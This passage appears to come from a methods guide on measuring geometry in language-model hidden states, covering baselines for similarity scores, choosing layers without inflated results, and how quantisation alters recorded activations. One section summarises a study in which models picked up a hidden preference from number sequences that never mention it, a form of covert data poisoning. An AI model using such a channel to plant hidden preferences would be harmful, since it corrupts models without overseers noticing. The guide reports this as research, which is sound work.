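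They also report a mean CKA of 0.9997 between English and French or German sentences in Mistral-7B, and conclude that the languages truly converge. But they required as few as three shared tokens per sentence pair, and by the formula above, three isotropic noise vectors of width 4,096 would give 0.9993. Real hidden states have a lower effective dimension and so a lower baseline, but without a comparison to shuffled pairs, 0.9997 is weak evidence of convergence.

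### The false alarms of Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates one table of hidden states to match the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over, ‖XR − Y‖ for the best rotation R. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, tested it as a warning of damage to a model. Raju made small changes to the weights of language models and counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 44% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for both CKA and Raju's own measure, Shesha. (A figure caption in the paper gives 38.7% and 6.5% for Procrustes and Shesha.)

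Raju attributes the difference to small changes that accumulate in low-variance directions, but it probably has a simpler cause, the scale of the scores. When Raju doubled the noise from 0.01 to 0.02, Procrustes distance roughly doubled, from 0.019 to 0.037, while Shesha's drift score quadrupled, from 0.003 to 0.012. Procrustes distance is a length, so it grows in proportion to a small disturbance. Shesha's drift score is 1 minus the correlation between two tables of distances, which grows with the square of the disturbance. Procrustes distance will therefore reach a common alarm threshold first. At a noise level of 0.5, however, Shesha's score was the higher of the two, at 0.716 compared with 0.414.

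The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, supports this explanation. On the same kind of small weight changes, the AUROC for detecting real damage was 0.988 for Procrustes distance, 0.990 for Shesha and 0.987 for CKA. Setting a separate threshold for each measure would therefore remove most of the difference. The alarms were false only as predictions of lost accuracy. They would correctly support a claim that the geometry had changed, because the hidden states had moved.

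### What a disagreement means

The claim that false statements are more unevenly spread than true ones "in representation space" implies that the result holds for any reasonable distance. A difference that appears with Euclidean distance but not with cosine distance refutes that general claim, but is expected under the narrower claim that the vectors for false statements vary more unevenly in length. Similarly, a claim about direction should hold with cosine distance but may fail with Euclidean distance, where differences in length can hide differences in direction.

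Arguably, no distance in the original coordinates deserves special status. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied a layer's hidden states by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which changed the geometry but not the predictions. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between the old and new lists of 10 nearest neighbours, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list, was 0.72. Lists with that overlap share more than 8 of their 10 entries, so fewer than 20% of neighbours changed, not about 28% as Cain concludes.

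The argument applies less fully to transformers. Most of them normalise each hidden state before passing it to a block, essentially dividing it by its length. The weights can compensate for a rotation, but not in general for stretching one direction, because stretching changes the length by which the network divides. Normalisation is also a reason to prefer cosine distance, because it removes almost all information about overall length from the next block's input. Length still matters, though, because adding a block's output to a long hidden state changes its direction less than adding the same output to a short one.

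A researcher can also base the distance on how the network uses its hidden states. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, measures the size of a difference v between hidden states as ‖W_U v‖, where W_U is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. Directions that have no effect on the scores add nothing to this distance. Cain's transformation leaves the distance unchanged, because the change in the weights cancels the change in the hidden states.

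This reasoning is strongest at the final layer, where the model applies W_U. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared identical tokens in different contexts and found that both Euclidean and angular distances correlated more strongly with differences in the model's predictions as depth increased. At early layers, a distance based on predictions may miss information that later layers use.

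The researcher should therefore choose her distance, and write down why, before she looks at the results. She has a reason to use Euclidean distance if she believes false statements differ in how strongly they activate the network. Centred cosine is the better choice if she believes their activations point in more varied directions, and Mahalanobis distance is better if she wants to rule out a few high-variance directions as the cause. She should then report the other distances too, each with its own random-label baseline, because the chance level of the gap depends on the distance. For example, hubness nearly vanished from Gaussian data once the points had equal lengths.

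Suppose her skewness gap is 0.7 with Euclidean distance and 0.1 with centred cosine (both numbers are invented). If she predicted a difference in length, the small cosine gap fits her prediction, but the Euclidean gap still has to exceed the gaps from random labels, which it did not in the earlier example. If she predicted a difference in direction, the small cosine gap counts against her prediction. If she made no prediction and kept the larger gap, she also has to keep the larger of the two gaps in every shuffle.

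## Consistency from layer to layer

A result that holds for several distance metrics may still depend on the layer. The researcher found her skewness gap at layer 14. Similar gaps at layers 13 and 15 would be much weaker evidence than two independent replications, because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same numbers.

Each layer of a transformer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state:

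h₁₅ = h₁₄ + u₁₅.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The hidden states at layers 14 and 15 both contain the token's starting vector and the first 14 updates, and they differ only by u₁₅. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every update is 30% as long as the hidden state it is added to and at right angles to everything before it. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and layers ten apart have a similarity of 0.65.

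Chance patterns also carry over from layer to layer. Suppose the researcher projects her 200 statements onto one direction at layer 14 and again at layer 15, and the two sets of positions correlate at 0.96. If she assigns labels at random many times, the gap between the group means at layer 14 will also correlate at 0.96 with the gap at layer 15, and the two gaps will have the same sign about 91% of the time. Confounds persist too. For example, if an early layer adds information about a statement's length, later layers contain it unless one of them cancels it.

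Agreement between neighbouring layers can rule out a fault in the recording of a single layer. To replicate the result, she needs new statements.

### What a layer profile can look like

A real property need not appear at every layer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three language models 144 prompts asking which month comes a certain number of months after another. They altered the hidden state either at the starting month or at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Changes at the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token mainly in the final third. A claim about the model's answer may therefore hold only in late layers, so a null result at layer 5 would not count against it.

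Many properties are easiest to decode in the middle of the network. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states from each layer as text embeddings for 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often about halfway through, did better than the final one. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes similar results for multilingual models, where correlations between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through and then declined. In the dead-salmon experiments, BERT was better than its randomised copies at tagging parts of speech only in the middle layers.

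Not every model performs best at a middle layer. Four of the five vision models that Skean and colleagues tested improved all the way to the final layer. The exception was the only one trained to predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. They conclude that this kind of training causes the peak in the middle. But one model is weak evidence, and BERT, which does not predict text in order, also did better at an intermediate layer than at its last.

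Consistency across layers therefore means that the statistic changes smoothly from layer to layer, even if its values differ, and that new data produce a similar curve. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because the residual stream also makes the curves from shuffled labels fairly smooth. To test whether her curve is reproducible, the researcher can split her cities in half and compute a curve from each half. If truth had no relation to the hidden states, the two curves would usually differ. A confound such as length would affect both curves, so she would still need the text baselines.

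### Curves that reflect the measurement

A reproducible curve may reflect how the statistic works rather than what the network does. Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the tokens of a prompt spread over different directions. They computed the entropy

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the tokens' total squared length along each main direction. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia it fell sharply in the middle layers. The layers' updates showed only mild compression, and most of the drop appeared when the network added them to the residual stream. Skean and colleagues interpret this as the network filtering out noise.

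A single very long hidden state could produce the same drop. If 100 tokens have equally long hidden states at right angles to each other, exp(S), the effective number of directions, is 100. If one of them becomes 100 times as long as the others, exp(S) falls to about 1.1, although the other 99 are unchanged. Scaling all hidden states to the same length before computing the entropy would show whether this explains the drop.

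*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Its 818,904 measurements come from running 2,748 prompts through ten models and measuring at about 30 layers per model, so there are far fewer independent examples than measurements.

Their statistic uses four tokens at a time. There are three ways to divide four tokens into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances. The statistic δ is half the difference between the two largest sums. It is 0 in a tree, where those two sums are always equal. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens for each prompt and layer, and divided δ by the largest distance in the sample. These are the medians for Qwen2.5-7B:

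| Prompts | Embedding | Middle layers | Final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Programming | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The median was lower in the final layers than in the middle layers in all 40 combinations of model and dataset. Yang and colleagues conclude that the final layers are more tree-like.

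This profile is highly reproducible, but the formula in the paper cannot produce these values. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41. Dividing by the diagonal, 1.41, gives 0.29, the maximum for any four points under Euclidean distance. For any other distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the limit is 0.5. The published values must therefore come from a different formula or an error. Until that is resolved, the drop is not good evidence that the final layers are more tree-like.

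The way hidden states are recorded can also cause a jump at the last layer. Widely used software for Llama and Qwen models normalises the final hidden state before storing it, but not the earlier ones. A researcher who sees such a jump should repeat the measurement on the final state before normalisation.

### Did CLUE measure separation or length?

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to judge whether a model had solved a problem correctly. For each solution, they subtracted the hidden state at the start of the model's written reasoning from the one at the end, at every layer. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions, giving two centroids per layer. They classified new solutions by the nearer centroid, using the Euclidean distance averaged over all layers, so they did not have to pick a best layer. On a 2024 mathematics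 competition, this method correctly classified 80.9% of one small model's solutions.

Liang and colleagues then plotted the Euclidean distance between the two centroids at each layer. It rose with depth and typically peaked in the final layers, which they take as evidence that deeper layers separate correct from incorrect solutions more clearly.

They did not separate this rise from growth in vector length. They didn't divide the distance by the spread within each class, repeat the measurement with cosine distance, or compute it for shuffled labels. Doubling the length of every difference vector would double the distance between the centroids, for both real and shuffled labels, without changing any prediction of a nearest-centroid classifier. With 10,000 independent solutions per class, the shuffled-label distance would be about √(2/10,000), or 1.4%, of the typical distance between a solution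 and its class mean.

Some evidence suggests that the separation is more than growth in the vectors' length. When Liang and colleagues projected the vectors onto their two main directions of variation, the classes largely overlapped in early layers and formed compact clusters in the final ones. Such plots don't depend on overall scale, but they show only two directions, and the classes may already be separate along others in the early layers. The AUROC of the nearest-centroid rule at each layer would settle the question, because multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change it.

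Haim and McNamee compared distances between hidden states with differences in the model's next-token predictions. For different tokens, Euclidean distances had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth, whereas angles began to track them in the final third of the layers. For identical tokens, both measures tracked the predictions, as described earlier. Euclidean distance may therefore be reasonable for CLUE, which always uses the same two tokens, the markers that open and close the reasoning. However, Haim and McNamee used rank correlations within each layer, which are unaffected by growth in the length of hidden states across layers, so their results don't validate CLUE's rising curve.

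### The best-layer problem

Researchers often run a test at every layer and report the best result. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher runs 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81.

The correlation between layers lowers this figure. If the 32 layers behaved like 8 independent ones, it would be 34%, still far above 5%.

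A Bonferroni correction would control the false positives, but it doesn't account for the correlation between layers. Each layer would need a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles. If the 32 layers behaved like 8 independent ones, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.2% instead of the intended 5%, so the test would miss real effects unnecessarily.

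The same problem arises when researchers compare the best layer with a fixed one. Skean and colleagues report that the best intermediate layer beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average, and *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier study, reports a gain of at least 2%. If a network had 24 equally good layers and each score had an independent error of 1 point, the best layer would beat the final one by almost 2 points on average. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, so the inflation is probably smaller, and a gain of 16% is too large to come from selection alone. Researchers could remove the inflation by choosing the layer on half of the tasks and measuring the gain on the other half.

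*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) provides a measurement of the inflation. The researchers trained probes on every second layer of four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. The training set had 400 textbook-style questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The test set had 100 other questions in four writing styles. For each combination of model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set itself.

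They also trained probes on shuffled labels. The mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, about what one would expect from chance. At the best layer, it was higher:

| Writing style | Real labels, best layer | Shuffled labels, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 |

These are averages over the four models. The highest value for a single model with shuffled labels was 0.622. Choosing the best layer can easily produce such values. If a probe ranks 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers at random, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041, and the highest AUROC among 16 independent layers would average about 0.57.

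The layers were clearly not independent, though. For one combination of model and style, the best layer scored 0.497 with shuffled labels, so all 14 layers scored below 0.5. If the layers were independent, that would happen about once in 16,000 tries.

A best-layer score should therefore be compared with the best-layer column for shuffled labels, not with 0.5. In textbook style the real labels still do far better, but for clinical notes the margin is only 0.053. That margin may understate the probes' performance, because the shuffled scores may come from an earlier protocol that tested each of the other styles on all 500 questions. Under that protocol, the real score for clinical notes was 0.704. Mishra and colleagues don't give the number of shuffles, so readers can't compute a p-value from either comparison.

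The choice of layer also affects their main conclusion. They report that changing the writing style lowers the AUROC by 0.095 on average, while switching to a different set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA, lowers it by 0.21, about twice as much. But they tested each writing style at its own best layer and MedMCQA at the layer that was best for textbook questions. When they tested the writing styles at the layer that was best for textbook questions too, the drop was 0.160, so switching datasets lowers the AUROC only about 1.3 times as much as changing the style.

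### Choosing the layer on separate data

The simplest remedy is to use different statements for choosing the layer and for measuring the result:

1. Divide the statements into training, selection and test sets, keeping all statements about a city together.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Choose the layer with the highest accuracy on the selection set.
4. Measure the accuracy at that layer, once, on the test set.

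The test accuracy is then an unbiased estimate for the chosen probe, however many layers she tried. To get a p-value, she can keep the probe fixed and shuffle the test labels. For skewness, she can similarly find the layer with the largest gap in one half of her statements, then run an ordinary random-label test at that layer in the other half.

Setting aside statements for choosing the layer leaves fewer for testing. If the researcher divides her 60 held-out statements into 20 for selection and 40 for testing, the standard deviation of an accuracy near 90% rises from 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points. With only 20 selection statements, she may also choose a layer that is not the best, which may lower the accuracy but doesn't bias the result.

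### The maximum-statistic test

Alternatively, she can use all the statements for both purposes and include the choice of layer in the shuffles:

1. Compute the statistic at all 32 layers with the real labels, and record the largest value.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use that same shuffle at every layer.
3. Repeat the analysis at all 32 layers, including any fitting, and record the largest value again.
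4. Do steps 2 and 3 K times.
5. Compute the p-value as before, with b counting the shuffled maxima that equal or exceed the real maximum.

If the labels are unrelated to the hidden states at every layer, the real maximum comes from the same distribution as the shuffled maxima, so the p-value is valid however strongly the layers are correlated. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would destroy the correlation, which would usually make the shuffled maxima too high and could cause the test to miss a real effect.

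In the earlier invented example, the skewness gap of 0.7 at layer 14 had a p-value of 0.162. Suppose this was the largest gap at any layer, and 583 of the 999 shuffles produce a gap of at least 0.7 at some layer. The p-value is then 584/1,000, or 0.584, so the researcher has no evidence that the gap is unusual. However, her probe's accuracy of 90% is far above the 63% expected from the best of 32 guessing probes.

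The test also gives a threshold for individual layers. If the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is 1.4, a researcher can call any layer with a gap above 1.4 significant without further correction.

Some statistics vary more at some layers than at others. The Euclidean distance between two random groups, for example, is larger in late layers, where hidden states have larger norms. The maximum across layers for each shuffled labelling would then nearly always come from a late layer, which could hide an effect in the middle layers. To prevent this, a researcher can subtract the statistic's mean over all labellings at each layer and divide by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. She should include the real labelling when calculating the mean and standard deviation, so that real and shuffled values are processed in the same way.

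A significant maximum at one layer does not show that the property peaks there. Mishra and colleagues found that, in the median case, eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. The best scores formed a plateau in the upper part of each network. To estimate where a peak lies, the researcher can draw cities at random with replacement, find the best layer, and repeat this many times. If the best layer ranges from 12 to 20, she can report that range but not a peak at layer 14.

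### Testing every combination

A researcher chooses a distance metric and a level of numerical precision as well as a layer. Four metrics, three levels of precision and 32 layers make 384 combinations. Specification-curve analysis, a method from the social sciences, computes the result for every reasonable combination and plots the results from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether the reported result is typical or one of a few favourable ones.

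The 384 combinations share the same statements, so their results are not independent. A labelling that produces a positive skewness gap in one combination tends to produce one in many others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the gap is positive in 290 combinations, or 76%. This would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference if the results were independent, but correlation between them weakens it. If all 384 results were perfectly correlated, the share of positive gaps would always be 0% or 100%, even for random labels.

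The maximum-statistic test also works here. She applies each shuffle to all 384 combinations, standardises the results within each combination, and takes the largest, which tests whether any combination shows an effect. To test whether the effect holds more generally, she can compare the median of the real results with the medians from the shuffles. She only has to run the network over her statements three times, once for each level of precision. With 999 shuffles, she has to compute the statistic about 384,000 times, which is manageable for one as simple as skewness.

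The median can hide an effect confined to a few layers. If the gap exists only at layers 12 to 20, it is absent from 72% of the combinations, and the median will be close to zero. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which layers her claim covers, based on earlier studies or separate data.

The researcher should likewise include only the distance metrics that are appropriate for her claim. But a claim about the network's geometry should not depend on how many bits she used to record the representations.

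## Extracting hidden states at low precision

The network in the invented example has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A researcher whose graphics card has 8 gigabytes of memory will probably use the 4-bit version. The hidden states she extracts will then differ from those of the original network, and the difference could create or hide the patterns she is looking for.

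### Three sources of rounding error

Quantising the weights rounds them before the network runs, so each layer computes a slightly different update and the errors accumulate through later layers. Some systems also round activations while the network runs, to reduce the compute needed for arithmetic, and those errors accumulate too.

Errors also arise in 16-bit arithmetic, which most researchers use even when they don't quantise anything. Of the two common formats, float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits but can't represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 has a much wider range but keeps only 8 digits. In bfloat16, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so if a layer adds 0.2 to a coordinate of 100, the result is still 100. Small coordinates keep their precision, because each number's rounding error depends on its own size.

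Finally, a researcher can round the hidden states after extraction to save disk space. The network has finished running by then, so the rounding errors can't spread to other layers. Small studies have little reason to do this, since the 26 million numbers in the invented example take up only about 105 megabytes at 32 bits.

Many papers call 16-bit numbers "full precision", so their comparisons leave out the errors of 16-bit arithmetic, which are usually small but not zero. *Study 2 registration*, an August 2026 plan for a study of the model Qwen3-4B, reports that two software packages running the same 16-bit weights agreed on the most probable next token at 98.9% of positions. Researchers with enough computer memory can check for these errors in their own work by also running the network in 32-bit arithmetic.

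### Uniform rounding and outliers

Uniform rounding replaces each number with the nearest multiple of a fixed step s. In the version that Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use by default, the largest coordinate of a vector h sets the step for all the others. Without clipping, the formula for b bits is

Q(h)_j = s × round(h_j / s), with s = max|h_j| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

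Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 100 and the other 4,095 have magnitudes around 1. The quantisation step is 100/127, or about 0.79, at 8 bits and 100/7, or about 14.3, at 4 bits.

| Original coordinate | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.1 | −0.79 | 0 |

Any number smaller than half a step becomes zero. At 4 bits that includes everything below 7.1, so only the outlier survives.

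Lower precision can abruptly change a result about decodability. In the earlier example, a single coordinate separated true from false statements almost perfectly. If the group means on that coordinate are 0 and 1, 8-bit rounding gives nearly all members of one group the value 0 and nearly all members of the other 0.79, so a probe still separates them. After 4-bit rounding, both groups have the value 0 and the probe performs at chance. If the outlier is 100 in every statement, 4-bit rounding also makes all 200 hidden states identical, and the skewness of their distances is undefined.

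Sharing each scale among fewer coordinates limits the error an outlier causes. With a separate scale for each coordinate (or channel), the outlier affects only its own coordinate. With a separate scale for each group of 64 coordinates, 63 of the 64 groups don't contain the outlier. If their values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest magnitude in a group is typically about 2.6, which gives a 4-bit step of about 0.37. The group with the outlier still loses its other 63 coordinates.

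Another remedy is to rotate the hidden state before rounding and rotate it back afterwards. A suitable rotation spreads the outlier over all 4,096 coordinates, changing each by about 1.6. This reduces the 4-bit step from 14.3 to about 0.7.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu use the crest factor, a vector's largest value divided by its root-mean-square value, to measure how much outliers dominate the vector. The invented hidden state has a crest factor of about 54, slightly above the range of 7 to 47 they found for unrotated inputs to the linear layers of real models. After a full rotation, the inputs had crest factors of 3.5 to 3.9.

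### Rounding recorded hidden states

Rounding can make the hidden states of different texts identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested how often this happens by recording the last token's hidden state at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models for 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The rounding used a single scale for each layer, set by the largest coordinate in any text. No two texts had identical hidden states in bfloat16 or after 8-bit rounding. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 pairs of identical hidden states, mostly in its deeper layers.

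A short calculation shows when collisions are impossible. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most s/2, so it moves a point in d dimensions by at most √d × s/2. Two points that start more than √d × s apart therefore can't end up in the same place. If m is the smallest distance between any two hidden states, there are no collisions when

s < m / √d.

At a width of 4,096, the largest coordinate must therefore be smaller than about 2m at 8 bits and m/8 at 4 bits. If two hidden states share the outlier of 100 and vary independently elsewhere with a standard deviation of 1, they are about 90 apart, so the limits are roughly 180 and 11. The outlier is within the limit at 8 bits but not at 4.

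Von Strauss uses this condition to locate the precision at which collisions begin. Meeting it guarantees that hidden states remain distinct, but states that violate it can also remain distinct, because rounding rarely moves every coordinate by the maximum amount in the direction that brings the states closer together.

A lack of collisions is weak evidence that rounding preserved the geometry, because rounding can shrink the distance between two hidden states from 90 to 1 without making them collide. Von Strauss also measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour and took the 1st percentile. Relative to the average length of the hidden states, this value shrank slightly at 8 bits and considerably more at 4. Researchers who must save disk space should therefore prefer 8 bits to 4, give each coordinate its own scale, and recompute their statistic on a sample of unrounded hidden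 states.

### Networks with quantised weights

Weight quantisers usually give each small group of weights its own scale, so they add noise rather than rounding most values to zero. For normally distributed weights in groups of 64, the 4-bit step is 0.37 standard deviations, so the typical rounding error is 0.37/√12, or about 0.11 standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to the input, each matrix's output is off by about 11% of its length.

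Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested how much of the original arrangement survives this noise. They quantised Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, a widely used method designed to keep each layer's output close to the original. They prompted the networks for facts and compared hidden states at the last token of the subject's name. CKA between the 16-bit and 4-bit networks was high at matching layers. It was low almost everywhere between the 16-bit and 2-bit networks, which suggests that the high values at 4 bits don't just reflect a high chance level.

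They also compared the 50 directions in which the hidden states varied most, using facts the 16-bit network recalled and the 4-bit network got wrong. The overlap with the 16-bit directions was above 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits. The expected overlap between two unrelated sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions is 50/4,096, or 0.012. 4-bit quantisation therefore preserved most of the geometry, even for facts the network could no longer recall.

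By the same measure, the error (the quantised hidden states minus the original ones) had an overlap with the original directions of about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the 4-bit error resembles random noise, while the 2-bit error interferes with the network's main features. But 0.3 is about 25 times the overlap expected for unrelated directions, so the 4-bit error is also concentrated in the main directions.

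The value of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. If the 2-bit hidden states had nothing in common with the originals, the error would contain the whole original signal with its sign reversed, so it would overlap with the original directions whatever caused the damage.

A 4-bit network's hidden states are easy to recognise. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) gave the same 3,000 questions to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models and trained a linear classifier to tell the versions apart. With hidden states from the last token of the prompt, the classifier's accuracy was 33% at the embedding layer, which is not quantised, and nearly 100% after the first quantised layer. Accuracy fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%.

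The signal was in the direction of the hidden states. Scaling them all to the same length did not change the classifier's accuracy, which peaked at about 60% when it was given only their lengths. The text that the three versions generated contained little of this signal. When the 16-bit model read the answers, a classifier using its hidden states identified which version had written them less than 40% of the time.

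This seems to contradict the high CKA, but the two measures respond to different changes. Suppose that rounding changes a weight matrix from W to W + E. The error matrix E is the same for every input. Each input vector can be written as μ + v, where μ is the mean that all the inputs share and v is the part that differs between them. The error in the output is then

E(μ + v) = Eμ + Ev,

and Eμ is identical for every input. A linear classifier needs only this constant shift to recognise the quantised network. CKA ignores it because of the centring, and Euclidean distances within a network don't change either. A 4-bit network's hidden states may therefore be a displaced and slightly noisy copy of the originals.

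Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their own precision from their internal activations. This worked for the quantisation method used in training but failed for other methods, and even for other group sizes. The shift would explain this result too, because a different quantiser has a different E and so produces a different shift.

A researcher should never combine hidden states recorded at different precisions. Suppose she records the true statements at 16 bits, runs out of memory, and records the false ones at 4 bits. Her probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting the precision, and it would still pass the label-permutation test and beat every text baseline.

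### What outputs can and can't show

Researchers often defend using a quantised model by showing that its perplexity has barely changed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated the inputs to every linear layer of four models, then rounded them to 4 bits. At the settings that kept perplexity lowest, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10% to 23%.

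Percentages of such different quantities are hard to compare, so a comparison at equal perplexity gives a stronger result. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the rounding errors with random noise of the same size left perplexity the same, but the model lost 3.1 times as much accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Perplexity still ranked the settings within each model correctly for 33 of 34 pairs.

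Most of the lost facts were rare. Quantisation was six to eight times as likely to remove a fact that was absent from the other three models as one that was present in all of them. If the researcher's statements mention obscure cities, quantisation could affect the hidden states she extracts more than perplexity suggests.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models on 13 datasets about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score did not change. The same could happen to the researcher's probe. If it gets 54 of 60 statements right at both precisions but gets six entirely different statements wrong at each, 12 predictions have changed.

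Behaviour can change even when a direction is preserved. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences generated by a model instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the copies picked up the preference, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning. When asked for their favourite animal, they answered "panda" with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for control models.

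Two 4-bit quantisers changed this preference in opposite directions. HQQ raised the probability to between 61% and 67%, and NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%. The controls stayed near 17% under both. The two quantisers' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%, so the arrangement of the errors must have mattered. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, the gap between the copies and the controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit value.

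Masud and Shefa also measured the direction that training had added to the hidden states at layer 14. Under HQQ it kept up to 98% of its original strength. Random noise of the same size left the direction similarly intact but lowered the panda probability by 1 to 22 percentage points, whereas HQQ raised that probability. They did not report the direction under NF4, so the evidence that behaviour can change while the direction stays stable comes only from HQQ and the noise. They measured the direction on prompts about numbers, so it could still change when the model is choosing an animal.

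Another result doesn't have this weakness. Quantising only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the panda probability to between 41% and 42%. The output layer comes after all the hidden states, so they were exactly the same as before, which shows that behaviour can change even when the recorded geometry doesn't.

The effect of an error on the output depends on its direction as well as its length. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, explains that a small error δ changes the next-token predictions by approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. Two errors that change Euclidean distances by similar amounts can therefore have very different effects on behaviour.

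Behaviour tends to change less at 8 bits. The panda preference stayed roughly stable under 8-bit HQQ. In *Precision Shapes Personality*, five models with fewer than a billion parameters took a personality test, and their answers shifted most with 4-bit NF4 and less at 8 bits.

### Repeating the analysis at each precision

The researcher can't assume that a published result for one quantiser applies to her own statistic, but she can test it:

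1. Choose a reference, such as the network in 16-bit arithmetic, and feed exactly the same tokens to every version.
2. Check that each quantised version still works, and set aside any that doesn't.
3. Train the probe at the reference precision and apply it unchanged to the held-out statements at the other precisions (a frozen probe).
4. Train a new probe at each precision, with the same training statements and settings (a refitted probe).
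5. Recompute the null distribution at each precision, using the same shuffles of the labels.
6. Compare the effects in sign, size and rank.

The frozen and refitted probes test different claims. A frozen probe shows whether the property still lies along the same direction, while a refitted probe shows whether it is decodable along any direction. Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a constant shift c changes the frozen probe's score to

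w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c.

Every score shifts by the same amount, w·c. The shift can move many statements across the probe's threshold and lower its accuracy, but it doesn't change their order or the AUROC.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and AUROC hold | Accuracy holds | The property lies along the same direction as before |
| Accuracy falls, AUROC holds | Accuracy holds | All the scores have shifted together |
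| AUROC falls | Accuracy holds | The property is still decodable, but along a different direction |
| AUROC falls | Accuracy falls | The property has become harder to decode |

A failure of the frozen probe may also come from the probe itself, which may rely on directions where the hidden states vary so little that even slight rounding noise can hide the variation. A stronger penalty on the probe's weights, chosen at the reference precision, makes this less likely.

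Rounding can change the spread of a statistic as well as its value, so the null distribution needs recomputing. In the invented example, the skewness gap was 0.7 and random labels gave gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that at 4 bits the gap is 1.2, but a few hidden states have moved far from the rest, and the standard deviation under random labels is now 0.9. The gap has grown by more than two-thirds, but it has fallen from 1.4 to 1.3 standard deviations from zero. If she reports only the precision with the most favourable result, she has to make the same selection in each shuffle, as she would for layers.

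She can compare the sign of the gap at each precision to see whether false statements are still the more skewed group, and its size to see whether quantisation has weakened or exaggerated the difference. To compare ranks, she can order the statements by their distance from the group mean at each precision and correlate the two orders. A low correlation would mean that different statements now produce the skewness, even if the gap is the same.

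### Testing for equivalence

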